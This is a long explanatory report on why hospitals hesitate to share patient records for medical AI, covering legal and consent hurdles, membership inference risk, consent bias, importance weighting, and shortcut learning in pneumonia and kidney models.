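A hospital's lawyers negotiate a data use agreement with the developer. They may argue over who pays if the data leak, whether the developer can reuse the records for another product, and who owns the trained model. Ten hospitals that each sign with one developer need ten agreements, and they need 45 more if every hospital also signs with every other. A single master agreement is simpler, but all ten legal departments have to accept the same text.

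A developer who wants data from ten hospitals can't have the full set until the slowest one finishes its paperwork. If each hospital has a 90% chance of finishing within six months, independently of the others, the chance that all ten finish in time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The developer can wait, or start without the slow hospitals and train on a narrower set of patients.

Security staff then check where the developer will store the records, who can log in and how the developer will delete them. Some data holders add outside scrutiny. Under NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service*, an advisory group must advise on each request for general practice records, and other organisations that receive the data through a research study should work on them inside a secure data environment. Checks can continue after delivery. In January 2026, NHS England spent five days auditing Cambridge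 University Hospitals and the University of Cambridge against their data-sharing contracts.

In the last step, extraction and mapping, an analyst has to find each measurement in the hospital's database, work out what the local codes mean and convert everything to common definitions. One hospital may record creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre and another in micromoles per litre, so the same blood sample reads 1.0 in one and 88 in the other. Many research networks use a shared format called the OMOP common data model. Paris, Lamer and Parrot (2021), in *Transformation and Evaluation of the MIMIC Database in the OMOP Common Data Model*, converted an earlier version of MIMIC, the Boston intensive care database, to this format. Two people working for 500 hours standardised 64% of the data items and matched 78% of the local terms to reference vocabularies. MIMIC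 is well documented and familiar to researchers, so an ordinary hospital's database could easily take longer.

The whole process of obtaining data can take years. *The road to hell is paved with good intentions* (Taylor, Crowe and colleagues, 2021) describes a British project on congenital heart disease that aimed to link existing national datasets. The researchers began setting up the study in March 2018 and needed two and a half years to obtain the data. They had to supply the same information in different formats to different bodies, and some of the organisations that held the data had too few staff to handle requests quickly.

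### Who carries the risk and who gains

The analysts who would prepare a data extract for the consortium often also produce the hospital's own reports and maintain its record system. If the model succeeds, the developer can sell it, including to hospitals that contributed nothing. A contributing hospital may get a discount, some co-authored papers and a model better suited to its patients. These benefits can be worthwhile, but they are uncertain and arrive years after the staff have done the work.

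Records are also worth money. In 2020 a group of American health systems founded Truveta to pool de-identified data and sell access to them. A hospital that gives its records to a consortium for free may weaken its position in a later commercial deal. Its researchers may also want to publish from the data first.

A hospital that shares data can spend years in court even if it wins. In 2019 a former patient sued the University of Chicago and Google over records that the university's medical center had shared for research on predictive models. The hospital had removed names but left in the dates of treatment. A judge dismissed the case in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

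In English general practice, the doctors who decide whether to share data face personal legal risk. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each practice controls its patients' records, and that the partners who run it decide what to share and bear ultimate legal accountability.

That control also gives them bargaining power. In May 2026 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, urged GPs to stop sharing patient data outside their practices for a month (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*). The main dispute was over the GPs' contract with the government. The union called the action lawful (BMA, *GPs in England say progress made but government offer is insufficient*) and expected patient groups to welcome it, citing concern about the American data company Palantir and security breaches at UK Biobank, a large research database of volunteers.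 A research project that depended on data-sharing agreements with GPs could lose its data over a dispute it had no part in.

### Foresight: a national model on hold

In June 2025, NHS England, which runs England's health service, paused Foresight, one of the largest medical AI projects in the world. The Foresight model learns from the sequence of events in patients' records to predict what will happen next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London were training it on de-identified data from about 57 million people. The data stayed in NHS England's secure environment, as did the model, according to King's College London's *AI to predict healthcare needs*.

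A joint IT committee of the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) raised the objection. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, both bodies said they had not known that researchers were training the model on GP data collected for Covid-19 research. They asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. NHS England agreed to pause while its data protection officer carried out a review.

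The pause has lasted much longer than one would expect of a precautionary review. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused in July 2026. The campaign group medConfidential reported in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the same notice was still there after the researchers published a preprint that August.

Whether the project broke any rules is disputed. medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner that NHS England could not show it had met its own obligations when it approved the processing. The group later wrote in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that NHS England had paused the project for breaking the rules. NHS England's statement to Pulse mentioned only strict controls and a review. Because the dispute is partly about what the law allowed, Foresight is an uncertain example of withholding data that could legally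 be shared. But a hospital board can see that a secure environment and official backing did not protect the project.

In February 2026 the government widened access to the Covid-era GP records. NHS England must now share them for other health research when certain conditions are met (NHS England, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). One condition is the patient's explicit consent, according to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025), which also reported doctors' fears that reusing the data would damage trust. The change helps studies whose volunteers have agreed to the use of their records, but it offers little to a project like Foresight, because nobody asked the 57 million people involved for their consent.

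### Weill Cornell and Dayton Children's

Weill Cornell Medicine in New York suspended a radiology AI project after finding that people had entered patient information into AI tools without permission. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that the institution discovered this on 6 September 2026 and disclosed it on 5 November, 60 days later, which is the longest that HIPAA lets an institution wait before telling patients about a breach. The information included diagnoses, treatment plans, dates and medical record numbers, but not names, addresses or Social Security numbers. Weill Cornell said the use violated its privacy policies. It found no evidence of misuse or unauthorised access, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training.

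The data still contained record numbers, so they did not meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard for de-identification. The researchers might have been able to do similar work lawfully with the required approvals and agreements. Reviewers who know of such a case have reason to examine the next request more slowly, even if that team has done everything correctly.

Hospitals face the same problem with tools that doctors adopt themselves. Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked the medical search tool OpenEvidence after a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026).

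WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reported on 27 November that a mother had filed a class action in federal court against the hospital, which is in Ohio. She alleges that it used Abridge, a tool that records conversations and drafts clinical notes, during her children's visits without meaningful informed consent. Van Alstin's *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (2026) reports a further allegation that recordings went to Abridge's servers and that the company used them to improve its products. The mother wants damages and an order to stop the hospital using the tool. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, and the case is pending.

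If her account is right, the hospital was sued while the vendor gained a better product. Other providers face similar claims. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a suit alleging that health-care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. A hospital's lawyers may advise against letting a vendor keep patient data for product development even if they doubt such claims will succeed.

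### A trained model can reveal whose records it used

A hospital that releases only the trained model, not the records, may still face these problems, because a model can respond slightly differently to a record it was trained on than to a new one. Someone who already has a patient's record may be able to use this difference to work out whether the patient was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference.

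The fact that someone's records were used to train a model can reveal medical information. Ntumba quotes Ben Glocker of Imperial College London, who gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a cancer. A person's presence in the training data could reveal that they have cancer, even if the blood tests alone do not. Learning that someone was among the 57 million people in Foresight's data would reveal almost nothing, because the data cover nearly everyone in England.

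Earlier tests suggested that this risk was low, but they averaged it over all patients. Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured it for each patient in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026). They tested models trained on seven established medical datasets, which included images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records. One dataset held 377,110 chest X-rays and another 21,799 electrocardiograms, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. The Technical University of Munich's announcement, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), reports that attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but could link some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty.

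An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose an attacker guesses whether each of 10,000 people was in the training data, does no better than a coin toss for 9,900 of them and is always right about the other 100. The overall success rate is

(9,900 × 0.5 + 100 × 1) / 10,000 = 50.5%

A reviewer who saw only that figure would probably call the model safe, and for 100 people it would offer no protection at all.

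The patients at greatest risk tended to come from groups that were rare in the training data, whether because of their disease, their demographics or the way a hospital had collected their data. Larger models also put more patients at high risk. Moritz Knolle, the study's first author, told Physics World that weak protection could make patients less willing to share data. If people from small groups withdrew, models would have even fewer examples from which to learn about those groups.

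It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. The attacker needs access to the model as well as the patient's data, perhaps from an earlier theft. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership does not by itself show a privacy risk, especially when developers trained the model on de-identified records. It would instead look at how much an attacker must already know and whether those details single out one person. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) takes a stricter view, since inclusion alone can reveal a diagnosis when all the training patients had the same disease. Both points can hold, so a model trained on one cancer clinic's records deserves more caution than one trained on a whole country's.

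Responsibility for privacy risks gives hospitals another reason to hesitate. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* concludes that, under the GDPR, a model's provider must reduce the privacy risk, and that organisations offering access to the model share responsibility if their systems expose it. A hospital that helps to build a model and then makes it available could have both responsibilities. Some protections limit what a model can reveal about any one patient, but Knolle says that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted them.

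### The ethical dispute over access

Doctors who favour caution usually start with confidentiality. Ali, a GP trainee in London, writes that patients tell doctors their most intimate stories when they are at their most vulnerable, and that doctors write these down in order to care for them. On this view, keeping the record implies a promise about how it will be used. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP during the Foresight dispute, objected to the use of data "beyond its scope" in RCGP (2025), the college's statement on the model. For Hawthorne, using data for something patients had not agreed to breaches their trust even if nothing leaks.

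Consent matters most to medConfidential. The group wants researchers to use only the records of people who are willing, and it wants patients to be able to see in the NHS app how others have used their data. It does not oppose AI research itself. It argues that researchers could train and test a model inside a secure environment and publish the medical knowledge they gain, without releasing a large model that might contain patient data.

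Removing names does not fully resolve these concerns. According to ZME Science, Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, acknowledged that it is very hard to be completely certain that nobody could identify a person from rich health data.

Another practical argument is that patients who fear their words will end up in an AI system may tell their doctor less or stay away, which makes both their care and the records worse. The BMA and the RCGP gave no figures for this in the Foresight dispute. There is better evidence that distrust reduces the data available to researchers. More than a million people in England opted out of data sharing in June 2021, after the health service announced a plan to collect GP records centrally, and the government postponed the plan.

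Supporters of wider access reply that leaving records unused also harms patients. Chris Tomlinson, Foresight's lead researcher, said in Medical Device Network's *AI to forecast health interventions based on nationwide NHS data* that a model can benefit all patients only if it is trained on data from all of them, and that research often excludes minority groups and people with rare diseases. Andrew Morris, director of Health Data Research UK, says in the institute's *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger* that researchers without GP records have seen only "the final chapter" of an illness. GP records contain the early signs, such as small changes in blood pressure and repeat prescriptions.

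The harm from withholding data is hard to see, so it affects a hospital's decision less. A patient whose record leaks can complain or sue. But if a model misses a patient's disease because it was trained on too few similar people, the patient will probably never find out why, and no one will blame the hospital that declined to share its data. An ethics committee that considers only the risks of sharing will therefore tend to refuse too often.

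But the reply does not justify every project. Morris was welcoming access to the records of people who had consented, so the argument for using GP data is not an argument for using it without consent. Foresight's benefits are also largely unproven. King's College London points to an earlier version that showed promise at two NHS trusts, but medConfidential says the national project's preprint contains no results from the secure environment, because the team had not asked for any to be checked before the pause. It is hard to tell patients that a delay has deprived them of a useful model when nobody outside the project has seen how well it works.

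Both sides accept research in secure environments, but they disagree mainly about using data from people who have not given permission. Asking everyone respects their choices but risks consent bias. Many people will refuse or never answer, and a model trained only on data from willing patients will have the least information about people unlike them.

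## Which patients are missing from the training data?

Many patients are missing from the training data for reasons other than refusing consent. Developers can get a patient's record only if the patient was treated at an institution that releases data and staff there recorded what the model needs. Consent or opt-out rules then exclude some records, and de-identification blurs or deletes parts of others. Finally, dataset builders drop cases that are incomplete or have no clear diagnosis. Any of these steps can change the mix of patients as well as their number.

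### One eye hospital's dataset

RAMSEs, a collection of eye scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, has unusually good documentation of these losses. Researchers built it mainly to test an AI model that diagnoses diseases of the macula, the central part of the retina. It covers 85,444 adults who first came to the hospital's retina clinics between February 2017 and July 2025 (Ong, Chopra and colleagues, 2026, *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*).

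Patients with failing sight are included in the training data only if they reach a clinic, usually by referral, and far fewer new patients did so in 2020 because of the Covid-19 lockdowns. They must also live in the area served by Moorfields, which covers about 6 million people in London, or 9% of the UK population. At their first visit, they need an OCT scan, a cross-sectional image of the retina, on a machine from one of two manufacturers. Patients who cannot hold still or get into position may not have a scan, though Ong and colleagues think this excludes very few people.

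The data exclude patients who have registered a national opt-out. About 7.0% of people in London had done so by July 2025, compared with 5.6% nationally. De-identification then shifts the dates in the remaining records and removes or groups rare values, which can identify a person but may also be the only examples of their kind. In RAMSEs, only one patient had a coded diagnosis of hydroxychloroquine retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by a drug for lupus and malaria, at their first visit.

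The last step, selecting patients whose records are complete enough to use, may exclude the most people. Only 25% of the patients have a macular disease recorded as a code at their first visit. Some of the others have a healthy macula, while for others the doctor described the disease in a letter instead of selecting a code. A developer who wants clearly labelled cases would therefore select patients partly by how their doctors record diagnoses. Visual acuity at the first visit is available for 44% of patients, and ethnicity for about 53%. Requiring all three items would leave about 5,000 of the 85,444 patients if the gaps were unrelated, but the real figure depends on how they overlap. Ong and colleagues plan to use software to recover more diagnoses from the letters.

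Missing ethnicity records also make other gaps in the data harder to notice, because nobody can count how many patients from an ethnic group are included or check how well a model works for them. In RAMSEs, the share of patients with no recorded ethnicity has grown over time.

Labels can also depend on which tests doctors order, a problem known as selective labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) studies this problem in American intensive care records. One of its outcomes is a raised level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, in the first 24 hours. The records contain this outcome only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. If a developer drops everyone else, the model learns from patients whose doctors already had some reason for concern, but a hospital may use it on all patients.

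### Which hospitals and countries supply the records

Early medical AI in the United States relied heavily on patients from three states. In *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) examined 56 studies of image-reading models whose US patients they could trace to specific states. Forty of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients.

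Intensive care research relies especially on the MIMIC records, which come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers anywhere can use them free of charge after a short training course and a signed agreement, which is much easier than spending years negotiating with ten hospitals. But all the models trained on these records are models of the same hospital's patients. The eICU database, which Ulichney and Coston used, is broader. It covers more than 200,000 admissions to many American hospitals, but all of those hospitals used a remote monitoring service from Philips.

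The United States and China supplied more than half of the datasets in a sample of clinical AI papers from 2019. For *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (2022), Celi, Cellini and colleagues drew two random samples of 300 papers and looked up where the data came from. Of the 505 papers with an identifiable country, 41% used American data and 14% used Chinese data. Five used data from India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, and two used data from Africa.

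These shares are rough. The American share was 49% in one sample and 33% in the other, a larger difference than chance would normally produce, so the reviewers may have labelled the samples differently. One sample also lists four datasets from North Korea, which looks like a mistake for South Korea. Such errors are too small to explain the overall concentration. However, both counts stop at 2019, and neither weights datasets by number of patients.

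Patients from a place that supplies no data may still resemble those in the training data. For example, a 60-year-old with pneumonia in Ohio may closely resemble one in Boston. The counts show where to look for a mismatch, but they do not measure its size.

### Who agrees, who refuses and who never answers

Among hospitals that release data, the way they ask for consent greatly affects who is included. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies in which researchers wanted to reuse routine health records. Across the 13 that used opt-in only, 84% of patients agreed. In the one study that used opt-out only, 96.8% of records remained available. The remaining study, in Australia, randomly assigned mothers to one procedure or the other for linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Researchers could use the records of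 21% of the opt-in group and 95.6% of the opt-out group.

The 84% average overstates how many patients usually consented under opt-in. Two American studies from around 2000 supplied about two-thirds of the patients, and one of them asked for consent from parents who had just finished a telephone interview about vaccinations. Consent rates in the 13 studies ranged from 19% to 99%, with a median of 66%. Patients agreed least often when asked by post.

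De Man and colleagues conclude that people who opt in are more likely to be male, better educated, richer and healthier than those who don't. The evidence for some of these differences is thin. Only one of the four opt-in studies that compared the sexes found that men agreed more often. Both studies that looked at education found that better-educated people agreed more often.

A New Zealand breast cancer registry in the review had a more serious gap. Of the women who had not consented, 13% had metastatic cancer (cancer that had spread to other parts of the body), compared with 3% of those who had consented. For the registry's 9,244 women with invasive cancer, these percentages imply that the consented data left out about a third of those with metastatic disease but only about a tenth of the others. Some of the missing women had refused consent, but staff may never have offered the form to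 others.

At Geneva University Hospitals, by contrast, the patients who agreed were sicker. The hospital posted a consent form to 44,819 former inpatients. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023) report in *REPRESENT* that 23% signed, 6% refused and 64% did not respond. The rest had died or moved. Cancer (7.6% against 4.2%) and heart failure were more common among those who signed than among those who did not respond, while dementia and drug abuse were less common. Those who signed were also older, and 64% of them were Swiss, compared with 48% of those who did not respond. Perhaps people with a long illness feel more involved in research, while those with dementia cannot easily deal with a letter. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot assume that asking for consent always produces a dataset with too many healthy patients.

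Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands got much higher consent by asking patients online and again at the registration desk. Lutomski and Manders (2024), in *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*, followed 101,437 new patients after the hospital switched to opt-in. In total 65% agreed, 8% refused and 27% gave no answer, but the groups differed considerably:

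| Patients | Agreed | Refused | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the Netherlands | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Born in Turkey | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| Born in Morocco | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Born in Syria | 44% | 13% | 43% |
| Aged 60 to 69 | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| Aged 80 or over | 54% | 6% | 40% |

The oldest patients were no more likely to refuse than people in their sixties. They were missing because they had not answered, a problem hospitals can partly fix. Early in the project, staff tried to telephone 700 patients who had given no answer. They obtained a decision from 363, of whom 87% agreed. Many of the others had no working number on file. Patients born in Morocco refused three times as often as those born in the Netherlands, and a reminder is unlikely to change that.

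Consent also varied by department, from 76% in neurology to 49% in obstetrics and gynaecology. The training data for a model of pregnancy complications would therefore lack about half the relevant patients, at a hospital where two-thirds of patients agree overall. The evaluation left out emergency patients, children under 16 and people unable to decide for themselves, so consent across the whole hospital could be lower.

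Asking in person seems to help. At a German rheumatology clinic, staff handed a consent form to 390 consecutive patients and 75% signed, according to *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* (2026). Those who didn't sign mostly lacked time or interest, or took the form home and never returned it.

### What opt-out leaves out

The evidence that opt-out avoids these distortions is weak. The review by de Man and colleagues includes only two opt-out groups, totalling 3,028 people. One comes from a 1999 Minnesota study that asked patients for permission and counted silence as agreement. The other is half of the participants in the Australian trial. That trial found no significant difference in education or income between mothers who opted out and those who did not, but only 25 mothers opted out, so it could easily have missed a large difference.

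England has much newer figures for a whole country. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) found that the national opt-out rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97% in June 2021, during the dispute over collecting GP records, and had reached 5.40% by January 2024. By March 2025 it was 5.6%, or 3.46 million people (medConfidential, *Opt out rates over time*, 2026). In a letter of August 2026, a minister said the number of people opted out had risen by about 60,000 over the previous four months, roughly 0.1% of the population (Stanciuc, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, 2026).

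Opt-out rates differ between groups, but not by enough to change the national mix of patients much. At the end of June 2021, 5.5% of women and 4.4% of men had opted out. Removing their records lowers women's share from 49.9% to 49.6%. People in their thirties opted out more than twice as often as those aged 90 or over. Rates varied more by area, from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear link to deprivation.

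It is much harder to find out whether people with particular illnesses opt out more often, because researchers cannot see the records of those who do. medConfidential argues that opt-outs have had no material effect on research, and that researchers would have publicised any damage they found. Tazare and colleagues think the effect cannot be quantified with the available data. Their view is more convincing, because researchers who cannot see the missing records may never notice the damage. But medConfidential fairly points out that predictions of disaster have rested on hypothetical cases.

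Tazare and colleagues also give a hypothetical example, in which anxiety and a rare cancer are unrelated but having either makes a person more or less likely to opt out. The remaining records can then contain a false association between them, which a model could learn. Losing patients at random does less harm. In another of their examples, a study of 10 million adults has an 80% chance of detecting a change in a cancer rate. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do.

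An opt-out rate of 20% is plausible. medConfidential cites polls in which about 20% of people believe they have already opted out. However, surveys are a poor guide to who has actually opted out. In Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, women were less likely than men to report opting out, the reverse of the official figures.

Some patients also stay in opt-out datasets only because they do not know they can object. Before Radboud changed its system, an internal check found that about nine in ten patients did not know that researchers might use their records.

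### Correcting the mix with weights

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 700 in group A and 300 in group B, and that 90% of A and 50% of B consent to the use of their data. Group B is 30% of the patients but only about 19% of the dataset (150 of 780). If developers know which groups are under-represented, they can give each patient from those groups more weight during training.

Importance weighting multiplies each patient's contribution to the training error by

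w(x) = P_deploy(x) / P_train(x)

where x is the patient's inputs, here just the group. For B the weight is 0.30 / 0.192 = 1.56, and for A it is 0.70 / 0.808 = 0.87.

| Group | Patients | In the dataset | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 630 | 0.87 | 546 |
| B | 300 | 150 | 1.56 | 234 |

The weighted total for B is 234 out of 780, which restores its 30% share. The same weights follow from the consent rates. A group's share of the dataset is its share of all patients, multiplied by its own chance of inclusion and divided by the overall chance:

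P_train(x) = P_deploy(x) × P(included | x) / P(included)

Rearranging gives

w(x) = P(included) / P(included | x)

Each patient's weight is the overall inclusion rate divided by the inclusion rate for their group. With 78% of patients included overall, the weight is 0.78 / 0.50 = 1.56 for group B and 0.78 / 0.90 = 0.87 for group A. Patients from a group that is included less often count for more because they also represent similar patients who are missing from the data.

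Real records have dozens of inputs, so developers cannot work out the weights from a small table. A common solution is to train a second model to tell the two sets of records apart. If it gives a probability g(x) that a record with inputs x comes from the deployment population, then

w(x) = [g(x) / (1 − g(x))] × (n_train / n_deploy)

where n_train and n_deploy are the numbers of records in each set. Ulichney and Coston estimate g(x) with logistic regression. They also correct for selective labels by dividing each tested patient's weight by the chance that such a patient gets the test. If doctors test a quarter of patients with certain inputs, each tested patient counts four times.

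All of this requires information about the patients who are missing. Bosmani and colleagues could not describe the 2,761 people who had refused, because the hospital's policy did not allow their data to be used even in a study of consent bias. England's opt-out dashboard gives separate totals by age, sex and region but not their combinations, so a developer cannot find out how many young women in Oldham opted out.

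### When weights cannot repair the data

Weighting cannot correct for a group with no patients in the dataset, because P(included | x) is zero for that group and the formula divides by it. RAMSEs contains no one under 18, so no weighting can make it informative about children.

A nearly absent group causes a milder form of the same problem. If only 5% of group B consented, the dataset would hold 15 of them and 630 from group A. Each of the 15 would get a weight of 12.9, and together they would make up 30% of the weighted data. An unusual illness or a typing error in one of these 15 records could noticeably change the model. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 148, although the dataset has 645 patients.

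Importance weighting also fails when inclusion in the dataset depends on the outcome even among patients with the same inputs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients with the same inputs die, and the dataset includes 40% of those who die and 80% of those who survive. The dataset then has 80 deaths among 720 patients, a death rate of 11% instead of 20%. Weighting can't correct this rate, because all 720 patients have the same inputs and so get the same weight. The method assumes that P(y | x) is the same among the included patients as among all patients, and here the selection has changed it.

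In an extreme case, the Geneva hospital mailed its consent form only to people who had survived their stay, so a dataset built from the signed forms would contain nobody who had died in hospital. It would lack most of the deaths that a model like Pacmed Critical is meant to predict.

How well developers can correct for the women missing from the New Zealand registry depends on what the model is for. If the model uses cancer stage as an input, developers can give more weight to the women with metastatic disease who consented. If it predicts which cancers will turn out to be metastatic, stage is the outcome and these weights are not available. A developer who knows the true rate of metastatic disease could then correct the average risk, but not errors that differ between kinds of patient.

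Ulichney and Coston used simulated data to test how much a hidden cause of selection matters. They let an unrecorded factor influence both a patient's outcome and the chance that the data included that outcome. As the factor's influence grew, every method they tried gave less accurate estimates of a model's error, including their own, which had performed best when the influence was mild or moderate. Developers can't tell from real records whether such a factor exists, so they have to judge from what they know about how patients entered the data.

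### Consent or the choice of hospital?

To compare the two causes, write P_hospital(x) for the mix of all patients at the hospitals that release data, before anyone asks for consent. If there are no other filters, the weight that a patient needs is the product of two parts:

P_deploy(x) / P_train(x) = [P_deploy(x) / P_hospital(x)] × [P_hospital(x) / P_train(x)]

The first bracket is the effect of which hospitals release data, and the second is the effect of consent. Suppose group B makes up 30% of a region's patients but 20% of those at the releasing hospital, and the consent rates are, as before, 50% for B and 90% for everyone else. B's share of the dataset falls to about 12%. Its weight is 2.46, the product of a factor of 1.5 from the choice of hospital and 1.64 from consent.

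None of the studies of consent or data sources described above estimates both bracketed terms for the same deployment population. Lutomski and Manders, and Bosmani and colleagues, compare patients within one institution, so they estimate only the second term. Kaushal and colleagues, and Celi and colleagues, count where data come from without comparing the patients, so they estimate neither. Estimating both would require the characteristics of all patients in a region, of those at the releasing hospitals, and of those who consented there.

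Which patients are missing probably depends on the consent rule. Under England's opt-out, consent changes the balance of the sexes by a fraction of a percentage point, whereas using Moorfields alone excludes about 91% of the UK population. For age and sex at least, the choice of hospital could therefore distort an English dataset much more than consent does. Under Geneva's postal opt-in, more than three-quarters of the people approached are missing, so consent could easily matter more. At Radboud, patients born in the Netherlands made up 90% of those with a known birthplace and 92% of those who consented. That overall change is small, but the share born in Morocco fell by more than a third, from 0.45% to 0.28%.

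## How does a mismatch with the training data make a model fail?

Gaps in the training data cause harm when the model has learned a pattern that holds only for the training patients, or when the disease is much rarer at the hospital using the model than in the training data. More records from the same hospitals can fix some of these failures but not others, depending on the cause.

### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

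The standard demonstration of shortcut learning is now eight years old. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of providers in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept all of Indiana's for testing. The AUROCs were:

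| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals did about as well at each one as the network trained on that hospital alone, but it scored 0.931 on a mixture of their X-rays.

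Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one can still score well. If ties count as half, its AUROC is the average of the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai (roughly 92% in the mixed test set) and the share of the other X-rays that come from the NIH (roughly 80%), which is (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule, higher than any of their networks scored at a single site.

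A network can easily learn this rule, because X-rays contain many clues to where they were taken. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that radiographers place in a corner to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have removed all the clues. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

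To check that unequal disease rates were responsible, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and only its division between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the two training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
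| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from did not help the model predict pneumonia, and its internal score was a good guide to its score in Indiana. When the rates were unequal, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the Indiana scores overlap.

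This failure is mainly concept shift. Marks of the hospital's equipment predicted pneumonia in the training data but did not in Indiana, so P(y | x) had changed. A million more X-rays from the same two hospitals would have reinforced the shortcut. Equalising the disease rates removed the advantage of using it, which suggests that pooling datasets with different disease rates can encourage such shortcuts.

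Shortcuts can also form within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a neural network identified the department from the image without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed visible differences between the two departments' images, such as inverted colours, only when they looked through them.

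Some shortcuts work across hospitals but are still clinically useless. In the NIH data, many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that detects the tube could pass an external validation and then miss patients in an emergency department, who don't have a tube yet. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to estimate, without external data, how well a model will generalise. But this method would not necessarily reveal that a model relies on the chest tube, because that shortcut also works at other hospitals.

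### A kidney model trained on male veterans

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, published a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead with an AUROC of 0.921. The training records came from 703,782 US veterans, about 94% of them men, and the model caught 56.0% of episodes in men but 44.8% in women.

DeepMind did not release the model, so outsiders had to rebuild it to test it. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024), a dissertation that includes work first published in 2022, describes an approximation trained on records from 118 veterans' hospitals. Cao used gradient boosting, the method behind Pacmed Critical, because the veterans' computing system could not efficiently train the kind of neural network DeepMind used. Half the patients in the University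 of Michigan test were women.

For kidney injury of any severity, the model did slightly better at Michigan (0.847) than among veterans (0.820), and about equally well for both sexes at Michigan. The problem appeared in severe injury, defined as stage 3 or worse:

| Model | Tested on | AUROC in women | AUROC in men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Veterans | 0.711 | 0.839 |
| Original | Michigan patients | 0.763 | 0.827 |
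| Updated with Michigan data | Michigan patients | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| Updated with Michigan data | Veterans | 0.691 | 0.828 |

The obvious explanation is a shortage of examples, since only 94 women in the whole veterans' cohort developed severe injury, compared with 2,150 men. If that is the whole problem, it is covariate shift. Cao tested this explanation by continuing to train the model on Michigan records, which added 10 decision trees to the original 160. At Michigan, performance improved for both sexes and the gap between them halved.

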